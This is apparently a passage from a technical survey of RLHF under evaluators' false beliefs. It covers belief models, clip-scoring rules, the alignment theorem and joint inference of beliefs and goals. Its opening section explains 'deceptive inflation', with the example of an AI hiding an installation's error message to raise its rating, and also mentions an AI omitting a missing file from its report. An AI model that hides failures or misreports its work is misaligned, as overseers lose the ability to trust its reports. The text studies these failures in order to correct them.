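### Probabilities over whole trajectories

In "When Your AIs Deceive You", the predecessor of this work, Lang and colleagues described the evaluator's beliefs in more detail. After seeing o, she gives every possible trajectory ξ a probability b(ξ | o), and her feedback depends on the expected return:

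F(o) = Σ b(ξ | o) · G(ξ)

This is a special case of the later framework in which the features are the individual steps an AI can take. The believed strength of a step is the number of times the evaluator expects it to have happened, with later steps counting for less if she discounts the future.

The earlier paper identifies two ways in which RLHF goes wrong if the developer ignores the evaluator's limited view. One is deceptive inflation, in which the AI makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding the error message from a failed installation. Suppose the evaluator believes that an empty log conceals an error with probability p. If a failed installation is worth −5 to her and an empty log with no error behind it is worth 0, she rates a visible failure −5 and an empty log −5p. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating whenever p is below 1. At p = 0.1, the rating rises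 from −5 to −0.5. A learner that knew p could correct for this by treating the −0.5 as the rating of a one-in-ten chance of failure and inferring that a failure is worth −5.

The other is overjustification, in which the AI makes an evaluator worse off to show her that its work is better than she thinks. Suppose she values a successful installation at 5 points and a failed one at −5, and reading a long log takes away 1 point. From a short log she thinks success is only 60% likely, so she rates it 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. She rates a long log that proves success 5 − 1 = 4. An AI trained on her ratings will produce long logs even if it never fails, and she will lose a point each time by reading one she didn't need.

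To correct for an evaluator's misjudgments, the developer needs to know the probabilities she assigns to what the AI might have done. Lang and colleagues use the same probability, p, for a log that is empty from the start and for one that goes quiet after the AI has installed a driver, though they note that the evaluator may be more suspicious in one case than in the other. A longer task would involve many more probabilities. Lang and Forré switched to features because they found it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire trajectories, and because nobody could write all those probabilities down.

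### When the developer does not know the evaluator's features

A list of features is shorter, but nobody has one for a real evaluator either. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a developer can replace the true belief model with a different one that has its own features. They say that the developer's model covers the true one if, for every valid reward in the true model, the developer's model has a valid reward that gives the same return for every trajectory and the same feedback for every observation. If the covering model is also complete, any reward in it that reproduces the evaluator's feedback gives the correct return for every trajectory, so the developer doesn't need to know the evaluator's actual features.

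Suppose software measures how firmly the fingers touch the ball and how far the ball moves with the hand, while the evaluator thinks only of grasping. If her grasping feature equals half the touch measure plus half the movement measure, then her value of 10 for grasping becomes 5 for each measure. The developer can leave hovering as it is. This translation is linear because each of her features is a weighted sum of the software's features.

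Lang and Forré prove that the developer's model covers hers if one linear translation Ψ does two jobs:

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory, and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every observation

The hats mark the developer's versions of the true and the believed strengths. The equation for observations is harder to satisfy. When a video fools the evaluator into seeing a grasp, the developer's ε̂ must also register touch and movement. If it registers the gap between the hand and the object instead, the learner will conclude that she was praising hovering, which is the original mistake.

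A model with more features covers more evaluators, but it also gives the learner more unknowns to infer. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A model with "goodness" as its only feature can trivially represent anyone's values, but to specify how good each trajectory is, the developer would already have to know those values. The approach is useful only if a person's beliefs are easier to find out than her values, which Lang and Forré assume without proving.

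### Using a foundation model to stand in for the evaluator

The practical proposal is to get the features from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as the one behind a chatbot. The network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and each number can serve as a feature. One version of the network reads what the evaluator saw and stands in for her beliefs. The developer gives each of its numbers a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum predicts her feedback. The developer then applies the same weights to the numbers the network produces from the full trajectory. The new weighted sum is the inferred return, which the developer uses to train the AI.

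For the robot hand, the version computed from the front video should classify the hand as grasping, so the weights come to favour grasping. The version computed from the hand's exact position should classify it as hovering, which those weights don't reward.

This works only if a linear translation exists from the network's internal numbers to the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré hope one does because research has found many human concepts represented linearly inside language models. In particular, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's internal numbers into features that people can interpret. The network must also be capable enough to recognise what the evaluator cares about. If she wants correct proofs, for example, it must be able to tell a correct proof from a flawed one.

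Making the stand-in share her mistakes is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. The one easy case is when the information is absent from what she saw, so that even a far more capable reader could not recover it. The same network can then play both roles unchanged. The procedure becomes ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model reads only what she saw while it is learning from her feedback. Developers could adopt this change without a theory of what anyone believes.

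If an evaluator misses a flaw that was in plain view, an unchanged network may detect it and treat her praise as praise for flawed work. Lang and Forré suggest telling the network to think "like a typical human evaluator", or training it further to do so. But a network can imitate someone's answers even if its internal representations don't match her beliefs. Some researchers have detected from a network's internal numbers that a statement was false while the network was asserting it. However, a network trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments developed internal representations that also helped to predict their brain activity.

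Another suggestion is to use an earlier, partly trained version of the network, in the hope that its blind spots resemble the evaluator's. Such a network may well overlook a subtle bug, but it may also overlook things that any person would notice. Its internal numbers may also mean something different from the finished network's, in which case the same translation would not work for both.

The proposal also has trouble with comparisons, which RLHF usually relies on. Comparisons show how much better one observation seems than another, but the learner's ratings could all be off by the same constant. This would do no harm if the feature strengths always added up to the same total, but in a foundation model they usually do not, so the error can favour some trajectories over others. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to experiments. Their paper reports none, and they describe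 the whole proposal as preliminary.

Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, the developer still needs evaluators who sometimes see what went wrong. By the completeness theorem, if the developer has no other knowledge of the evaluator's values, every kind of fault that can occur must show up in her beliefs about at least some of the observations. If an AI leaves a missing file out of its report, for example, she would have to rate some reports while knowing or suspecting that a file was missing. A developer can arrange this by removing files on purpose and telling her. Help from another AI may also work, since Lang and Forré cite research in which critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. If neither the developer nor the evaluator has thought of a fault, her ratings may contain no information about it,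 however well the learner models her beliefs.

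## Learning from people who misjudge what the AI will do next

An evaluator can see every step of a clip correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened next. Developers usually show people short clips, and most people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends with the car heading for the wall. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. They suspect that readers will prefer the second. The standard feedback model predicts the opposite, because it counts only what happens within a clip, and the scrape is the only damage in either.

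### Four ways to score a clip

A feedback model for clips gives each clip a score and puts the scores into the noisy-choice formula. The models differ in how they account for future reward. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than letting the agent carry on as usual.

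The standard score is the partial return, which adds up the rewards in the clip and ignores the rest:

Σ r(s_t, a_t)

Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, it is the sum of the advantages under optimal behaviour:

Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)]

The star means the agent acts optimally from then on. A clip scores zero if every action in it is the best available, and less than zero otherwise.

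Marklund and Van Roy use the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the clip's last state, s_T, to the partial return:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

Here V is the evaluator's own estimate of what will follow, and it may be wrong.

The fourth score, from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, sums the advantages under b, the policy that the evaluator imagines the agent will follow:

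Σ [Q^b(s_t, a_t) − V^b(s_t)]

Marklund and Van Roy's grid shows how the scores differ. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. A simplified version has a single row of seven cells, with the treasure in cell 7. The robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the treasure, where it can stay without losing points. It starts in cell 2. In clip A, it takes one step left, to cell 1, and in clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4.

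An evaluator with the false belief thinks clip A leaves the robot one step from the treasure, when it is really six steps away. She correctly thinks clip B leaves it three steps away. For the fourth score, suppose she also thinks the robot can only move right.

| Score | False belief: A | False belief: B | Correct belief: A | Correct belief: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
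| Advantage under optimal behaviour | 0 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 |
| Advantage under a robot that always heads right | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Under partial return, even an evaluator who knows the grid prefers to see the robot walk away from the treasure, because clip A is shorter. The next two scores, bootstrapped return and advantage, more sensibly put A ahead by 3 points for an evaluator with the false belief and B ahead by 2 for one with the correct belief. Their margins match because, when each action has only one possible result, the advantage score is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, and both clips start in cell 2. Under the last score, the evaluator with the false belief prefers B, because she does not expect the robot to use the shortcut she believes exists.

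Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a delivery game in which a vehicle must cross a grid to its destination without hitting sheep. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and it led to policies that served people's goals better. But the game was deterministic, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether people judged the quality of the actions or how much the vehicle's prospects improved between the first state and the last. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats the second possibility as a separate rule, change in expected return, and reports that both it and regret fit human preferences better than partial return.

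### What a learner makes of the false belief

Because clip A leads by 3 points, the evaluator who believes in the shortcut picks it about 95% of the time. A learner that scores clips by regret and correctly models the edge as a wall assumes that the evaluator also knows about the wall, so it infers a reward at the left edge. A robot trained on that reward would walk to cell 1 and push against the wall forever.

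A learner that uses partial return makes a different mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that this learner will mistake each state's value for its reward if people choose by bootstrapped return and the learner sees unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same state.

This can do great harm even when the evaluator's beliefs are correct. In one example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state because its attempts to leave rarely succeed. When it does leave, it enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to a goal worth many points, which sends it back to the common state. If the goal is worth 20 points and one in fifteen attempts to leave succeeds, the best policy earns about 1.1 points per step. However, the learner assigns the intermediate state a reward 16.8 points above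 that of the common state, and the goal a reward 18.9 points above it. An agent trained on these rewards stays in the intermediate state and loses a point at every step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues connect this to earlier experiments in which researchers trained agents on Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

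Confusing advantages with rewards is less harmful if the evaluator's beliefs are correct. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines that case. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary, using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, but agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

A learner can estimate r and V separately if it uses the bootstrapped return, because V depends only on the last state and cancels out when two clips end in the same place. Suppose two clips both start in cell 5, last three steps and end on the treasure, but in one of them the robot waits a step before setting off. The robot loses 3 points in that clip and 2 in the other. This 1-point difference doesn't depend on what the evaluator believes about the edges, so the learner can infer how much she minds a step spent away from the treasure.

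The learner can then return to clips A and B. Her choices put A ahead by 3 points, and the difference in step costs accounts for 1 of them, so the learner concludes that she rates cell 1 as 2 points better placed than cell 4. It does not need her reason for this rating, because it will not use her V to plan. The robot plans with the correct step costs and its own information about the wall, so it heads right.

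### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works generally if the evaluator's preferences satisfy two axioms about lotteries, which here are probability distributions over endless futures.

The first axiom is that, for some reward function, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward. The second links lotteries to clips. She imagines some policy for the AI and some rules for how the world responds. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer a lottery that begins with the first clip and continues as she imagines to one that begins with the second and continues the same way. The policy and rules she imagines can be wrong in every detail, but they must be the same for all clips. They must also make the share of time the AI eventually spends in each state independent of where it started.

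If both axioms hold, the theorem guarantees that some reward function r and value function V reproduce all her preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return. It also guarantees that, for any such pair, r alone expresses her preferences between lotteries. The AI can therefore discard V, along with the false beliefs in it, and keep r.

The main argument in the proof again uses clips that end in the same state. It assigns the best possible step a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. It then finds the reward of any other step by comparing a long clip that repeats that step with an equally long clip that mixes the best and worst steps. If the evaluator is indifferent between the clips when 30% of the steps in the mixture are the best ones, the repeated step has a reward of 0.3. Two reward functions that assigned different rewards to this step would also imply different preferences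 in some comparison of this kind, so they could not both fit the evaluator's preferences.

Some of these clips show a robot repeatedly leaving the same cell without ever going back to it, which nobody could film. The theorem therefore assumes more preferences than a developer could collect by recording a robot. The noisy-choice formula partly makes up for this, because how often someone picks a clip also shows how strongly she prefers it.

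Her beliefs do affect r in one way. In the proof, the recovered reward for each step is lower than the true reward by a constant, which is the average reward she expects in the long run. This makes no difference in a task that never ends, but Knox and colleagues show that a constant can reverse the aim of a task that ends on success. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal will hurry there, but if 2 points are added to each step, it gains 1 point per step and will avoid the goal for as long as it can.

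### What the simulations found

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who want a robot to go to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. Each step in that corner is worth 1 point and every other step 0. One person knows that the edges are walls, while the other believes they wrap around and so thinks every corner is close to the goal. Both compared short clips of random movement, and their choices followed the noisy-choice formula with the bootstrapped return as the score.

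The learner recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for 25 cells, though Marklund and Van Roy had made the problem harder by removing clips that ended in the same state.

Multiplying the first person's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning further. The noisy-choice formula explains why. If two clips have equally good endings, an extra point of reward in one raises the probability that she picks it from 0.5 to 0.73. If that clip already leads by 8 points because of its ending, the extra point raises the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999, which is very hard to detect. Using only pairs of clips with the same ending sped up learning, especially when the value estimates were large.

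These simulated people chose by exactly the formula that the learner assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when people use a different one. If people ignore the future and judge by partial return, the learner still recovers their rewards, because it can set V to zero. If they judge actions by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, the learner fails because it mistakes their advantages for rewards, and the robot on the row of cells again pushes against the wall. The delivery game experiments do not rule out this failure. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would cover people who judge by the change in prospects over a clip.

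### What the theorem assumes

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any values fit any behaviour, because the learner starts with assumptions about how the evaluator chooses. It assumes that, more often than not, she picks the clip she prefers, which rules out a person who always acts against her own values. It assumes that she sees the same steps as the learner, which excludes the hidden error messages and missing files of the previous section. It also assumes that her beliefs affect the score only through one number attached to the last state.

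Clips also contain more information than the choices of Ruth, the user who underrated her booking assistant. Her bookings showed only whether she delegated, but an evaluator comparing clips sees what the AI did and reacts to it. Marklund and Van Roy contrast clip comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning in the same way.

The evaluator's beliefs about what the AI will do next probably depend on the whole clip, not only its last state, because the clip is also evidence about the AI's competence. Suppose two clips of a self-driving car end in the same place at the same speed. In one the car drives steadily, and in the other it swerves for no reason and recovers. The evaluator doesn't mind a harmless swerve, but it raises her estimate of the chance of a later crash from 1% to 4%. If she values a crash at −100 points, the steady clip is worth 3 points more to her, and she picks it 95% of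 the time. The learner gives both clips the same V, since they end in the same state, and infers that she dislikes the swerve itself by 3 points. A car that learned this would accept a dent she values at −2 points to avoid a swerve she doesn't mind. The pairs of clips that worked best in the simulations don't prevent this error.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) bases a training method on the assumption that viewers expect the behaviour they are watching to continue. Its score is a bootstrapped return that uses the future value of the policy that produced the clips, plus a limited error. Unlike regret, this score does not require evaluators to know the best policy. In the robot tests, however, the simulated evaluators estimated the future from what the robot actually did after the clip, so the tests do not show what happens when a clip gives a false impression.

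If V depended on the whole clip, the learner could fit any preferences by setting every reward to zero and letting V equal whatever score each clip needs, and it would then learn nothing about rewards. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a smaller change, in which the learner models how each clip changes the evaluator's beliefs about the environment, but they do not develop it. A developer could also let evaluators watch the AI for a while before comparing clips, so that no single clip changes their opinion much.

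### Which beliefs an evaluator should hold

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* examines what an evaluator ought to believe about the agent she is helping to train. In its simplest example, an agent can take a safe action, which earns nothing, or a risky one, which leads to a second decision where the agent either wins or loses. The evaluator compares only the first steps. If the amounts won and lost are equal, she should prefer the risky step only if the agent will lose less than 50% of the time.

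Suppose the agent wins or loses 1 point if it takes a risky step, and it will lose 60% of the time. An evaluator who thinks the agent plays perfectly prefers the risky step, and the trained agent loses 0.2 points on average. If the agent will lose only 40% of the time but the evaluator expects it to fail, she prefers the safe step and gives up an average gain of 0.2 points.

A learner using the bootstrapped return would treat the evaluator's overconfidence as part of V and discard it. The learner would then need to know how often the agent loses to choose the right first step. The paper instead considers methods that train the agent to act as the evaluator prefers, so her mistake directly affects the agent's behaviour.

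The paper defines an ideal belief as one that would lead the evaluator to give a fixed set of clip pairs the labels that would train the best agent. If the labels are unlimited and free of noise, and the agent can learn any policy, the evaluator should assume that the agent will behave optimally. With less data or a weaker agent, that assumption can lead to worse labels. The ideal belief is a theoretical reference point, and the paper does not propose calculating it for a real agent.

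### How much a false belief can cost

The paper proves a limit on the damage from one error. Suppose the evaluator compares single steps without noise, the trained agent respects all her preferences, and she misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ. Compared with the agent trained on ideal labels, hers loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

An error of δ can make her prefer a worse action only if that action is worse by at most δ. Each step discounts later rewards by a factor of γ, so the agent's discounted visits to that state add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ), and the total loss is at most δ / (1 − γ). With δ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 6 points.

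The proof treats the ideal belief as the true value of each action for the best trained agent, which is narrower than the definition. Suppose two actions are really worth 1 and 0. An evaluator who thinks they are worth 0.51 and 0.49 gives the right label, so her belief is ideal by the definition. Another who thinks they are worth 0.49 and 0.51 gives the wrong label, and the agent loses a full point, although the two evaluators' beliefs hardly differ. The limit therefore holds only if δ measures the distance from the true values.

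For several errors, the paper states the same limit with the largest error in place of δ. This is wrong when two errors concern the same state. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the evaluator underrates the better one by 0.6 and overrates the worse one by 0.6. She then believes they are worth 0.4 and 0.6, so she prefers the worse one and the agent loses 1 point. If the agent faces this decision only once, at the start, and γ = 0.2, the stated limit is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which is less than the actual loss.

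A more detailed proof in the appendix avoids the problem by assuming that each error changes the agent's choice in a different state. It weights each error by the share of time the agent spends in that state. These shares add up to no more than 1, so the total cannot exceed the limit set by the largest error. Errors about rarely visited states add little to the total. Doubling the largest error is enough to allow for two errors in the same state, and it raises the limit in the example to 1.5.

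### When accurate beliefs did not give the best agent

The paper also tests the effect of false beliefs in a simulation. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid to a goal worth 200 points, and two cliff cells that cost 200 points each lie on the straight line between them. With some probability, called the action noise, the agent moves at random instead of as intended. Simulated evaluators labelled clips using the advantage score, each assuming a particular level of noise, and the agent learned its policy directly from their labels. The table gives the average return of the trained agents:

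| Noise the evaluator assumes | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

At a noise level of 0.5, evaluators with the correct belief produced a better agent than those who assumed the agent was flawless (−7.36 against −8.45). The agent trained on the overconfident evaluators' labels learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. Correct beliefs also did best at 0.3, though by a small margin. At 0.1, however, assuming a flawless agent gave 3.11 and the correct belief gave 1.47, so the false belief was closer to ideal by the paper's definition.

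More accurate assumptions did not reliably produce better agents either. When the actual noise was 0.5, evaluators who assumed 0.1 produced a worse agent than those who assumed none. A developer choosing an assumption for this grid without knowing the noise would do well to assume a flawless agent, because the result was never more than 1.09 points below the best for the same actual noise. Assuming a noise level of 0.5 gave results up to 4.45 points below the best.

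The paper recommends showing evaluators a representative sample of the current agent's behaviour before they compare clips. Its study with human participants found that a single video can shift preferences. Judging by the table, showing the sample should help when the agent is clumsy but could make training worse when the agent is nearly flawless.

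## Algorithms that infer a person's beliefs and goals together

A learner can try to infer a person's beliefs from the same behaviour it uses to infer what she wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Anyone who knows that Ben hates anchovies will favour the second explanation.

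### Weighing pairs of beliefs and goals

Joint inference treats each explanation as a pair, made up of a belief b and a goal g. The learner works out how probable each pair makes the actions it has observed, a₁ to a_T, and multiplies this by how plausible the pair was to begin with:

P(b, g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(b, g) · P(a₁ | b, g) · … · P(a_T | b, g)

P(b, g) is the prior, the probability of the pair before the learner has seen any behaviour. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner divides each result by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a simple program that lists every combination, gives each a weight equal to its prior, and multiplies the weight by the probability of each new action as it happens. The program assumes the person being watched knows the true state of the world, so it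 pairs goals with states instead of beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose a user has booked eight of her last nine trips herself and delegated one to the assistant. The learner considers two beliefs she might hold about the assistant's success rate (60% and 95%) and two values she might place on a successful delegated booking (10, as Ruth does, and 2.63, as Anna does, who enjoys booking trips). Everything else is as before, with β = 1. The table gives the results for two priors. Under one, half of all users underrate the assistant and a tenth enjoy booking, and the other reverses these fractions.

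| Believed success rate | Value of a success | Probability of her choices | Prior if few enjoy booking | Posterior | Prior if many enjoy booking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.043 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 2.63 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 2.63 | 0.0016 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 10 | nearly 0 | 0.45 | nearly 0 | 0.45 | nearly 0 |

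Her choices almost rule out a user who underrates the assistant and also enjoys booking, because such a user would hardly ever delegate. The evidence is even stronger against a user who knows the true rate and wants someone else to handle the trip. But her choices don't change the odds between Ruth and Anna, which stay at nine to one in Ruth's favour under the first prior and nine to one in Anna's under the second.

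The prior therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a survey of what users expect or the circumstances of the choice. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library and finds it locked. If he went at noon on a Tuesday, he probably thought it was open, but if he went at midnight on a Saturday, it is more plausible that he expected it to be closed and needed a book badly enough to try anyway.

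De Font-Reaulx suggests that a person's other values can also supply a prior. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin surely values his health. In de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the value of the effects that the person expects it to have. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and thinks that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 12 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she came to believe that the vaccine did nothing, the 12 would drop to 0, but the −100 would stay the same. A learner that records only that she likes being vaccinated cannot distinguish the value that depends on her belief about the vaccine from the one that doesn't. But to predict from her dislike of flu that she will like the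 vaccine, the learner must already have a good idea of what she believes about vaccines.

### Lunch at a truck that isn't there

Cognitive scientists developed joint inference to explain how people read each other's behaviour. In their best-known example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. Sixteen people who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

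*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that reproduces such judgements. In the model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by the rules of probability, and chooses actions by the noisy-choice formula, with a small penalty for every step.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how beliefs and desires trade off in this model. Suppose the student values a Korean lunch at 60 and a Mexican one at 100, each step subtracts 1, and the far spot is ten steps beyond the Korean truck. If he goes to look, he ends up with a net value of 90 if the Mexican truck is there and 40 if he has to walk back for Korean food. Looking is better than eating Korean food straight away only if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 40%. If he valued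 a Mexican lunch at 80, the chance would have to be above 67%. His detour shows that he either wanted Mexican food very much or was fairly sure of finding it, but it doesn't show which. Turning back at the Lebanese truck also shows that he wasn't hoping for Lebanese food.

In the 2011 experiment, participants watched 78 of these animations, many of which stopped partway. They rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the hidden spot. Baker and colleagues used ratings from 16 people and compared their full model with two reduced versions, one in which the student always knew where every truck was and another in which he had beliefs but never updated them. The full model matched people's ratings substantially better than either. The 2017 study also tested a model in which walking took no effort and a rule that judged directly from the student's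 direction of movement. Baker and colleagues report that their model predicted people's ratings accurately and that each of its components contributed to the fit.

These results show that the model's inferences match those of human observers. They cannot show that the inferences are true, because the student was an animated shape with no real beliefs or desires. The model also has trouble with irrational behaviour. In five of the 78 animations, the student took a longer route than necessary to look at the hidden spot. No combination of beliefs and desires in the model explained this, so the researchers analysed those trials separately. Real users presumably behave irrationally quite often.

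### Ignorance and temptation

People also have weaknesses that look like preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds temptation to the things to infer. It uses a standard model in which a reward d days away counts for only 1 / (1 + k·d) of its full value. With k = 1, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. She would also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23 now, but on day 30 she would switch to the $100.

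Their algorithm considers many possible people, each with her own tastes, beliefs about the world, value of k and amount of random error. Some discount the future without knowing it, some foresee their own temptations, and some don't discount at all. The algorithm computes how likely each person would be to take the observed route, then weights her as in the trip example.

In one of their examples, Beth walks to a vegetarian café by a longer route that avoids a doughnut shop. She may have taken it because she knew the shop would tempt her. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If Beth thought it was open, she may have been going there and settled for the café, in which case her walk is weak evidence of whether she likes the café better than noodles. The algorithm considers both explanations. The more probability it assigns to her having believed the noodle shop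 was open, the more it infers that she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges. One group of 120 people had seen the walker choose the café before and were sure she knew which places were open. They rated temptation as the best explanation of such routes. Another 71 people saw a route without this background and explained it in their own words. They more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences. The algorithm also ranked these above temptation, because temptation explains the route only if the café is better than the doughnuts by a fairly precise amount. If the café is only slightly better, she would go straight to the doughnuts, and if it is much better, she could walk past them safely.

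In a third test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The algorithm estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people thought she did. The reported margin of error on that 54% is 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Even so, the result suggests that people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour the doughnuts. As in the food-truck experiments, the test compared the algorithm only with human opinion. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

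### How a user thinks the controls work

Researchers can check an inferred belief much more directly when they set the person's goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) do this for people who misunderstand a set of controls in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They first watch a person attempt tasks with known rewards and infer how she thinks the controls work. They then use that inferred belief to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown.

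The method assumes that she chooses well by her own understanding. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability, in her mind, that action a in state s leads to state s′. The value she sees in the action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

where R is the known reward, V(s′) is the value she expects from s′ onwards, and the sum runs over all the states that might follow. The noisy-choice formula turns these values into probabilities of actions. The algorithm looks for the T that makes her actual actions most probable.

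The algorithm needs data from several tasks with different goals. If a person presses buttons to reach a target and has only ever tried to reach one, her behaviour fits the absurd belief that every button takes her straight there. When she has tried to reach many targets, a single belief about the buttons must explain all her attempts.

Once the system has T, it can help her without knowing her goal. It works out where she expects her action to take her, then takes the action that will get her there, or as near as possible. If she presses "left" on a machine whose labels are scrambled, the system presses the button that moves left.

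The first tests used simulated users. One had the four direction buttons mixed up on a seven-by-seven grid, and another ignored inertia and thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually changed it. The algorithm recovered both beliefs well. On the grid, a standard learner that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed to infer the user's rewards, while one that used the recovered belief inferred them accurately. A method that tried to infer the rewards and the belief at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage algorithm. In principle, the two-stage algorithm can also run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the belief too difficult to learn.

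They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used, with and without the algorithm's help. Players tend to misjudge gravity in this game, and the algorithm found that their unaided actions would have made more sense in a slower version with weaker forces. With help, the players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

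This experiment provides only limited evidence about players' beliefs. Reddy and colleagues compared their assistance with no assistance, and the craft moved 30% more slowly when the system was helping, so some of the benefit may have come from giving people more time. Playing as if the game were slower also doesn't prove that someone believes it is slower. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, people might know the real physics but find it too hard to plan with, and so use a simpler version. The assistance works in either case, but telling a player the true strength of gravity would help only if she was wrong about it.

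The players also agreed more strongly that they understood the game's physics when they had help (6.00 against 4.58). The system had made the game behave more as they expected, which is convenient for players but gives them less reason to correct their mistakes.

The same two stages could distinguish Ruth from Anna. In a trial where the trips are not their own, a developer could pay both women a fixed sum for each correct booking and deduct a fixed sum for each failed one. The developer would then know roughly what each outcome was worth to them, and could use how often each woman delegated to infer the success rate she expected. This works only if their beliefs stay the same when they go back to booking their own trips.

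### Inferring beliefs from ratings

Developers often have no tasks with known rewards. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) infers a person's reward and false belief together from their ratings of a robot. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner stays out of the living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. A user who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for missing a room, although she would approve if she knew.

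Their method, GeReL, assumes that the user imagines how a sensible robot would act, given her goals and her beliefs about what the robot can do. She then rates the actual robot by how closely it matches. If π(a | s) is the probability that the robot she imagines would take action a in state s, her expected rating of a run with n steps is

rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_n | s_n))^(1/n)

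Suppose the top rating is 5 and a run has two steps. If she gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the rating is 5 × √0.36, or 3. If she instead gives the second step a probability of 0.01, the rating drops to about 0.5. The formula therefore lowers the rating sharply for surprises, even pleasant ones, so it would not fit a user who is delighted when the robot finds a clever shortcut.

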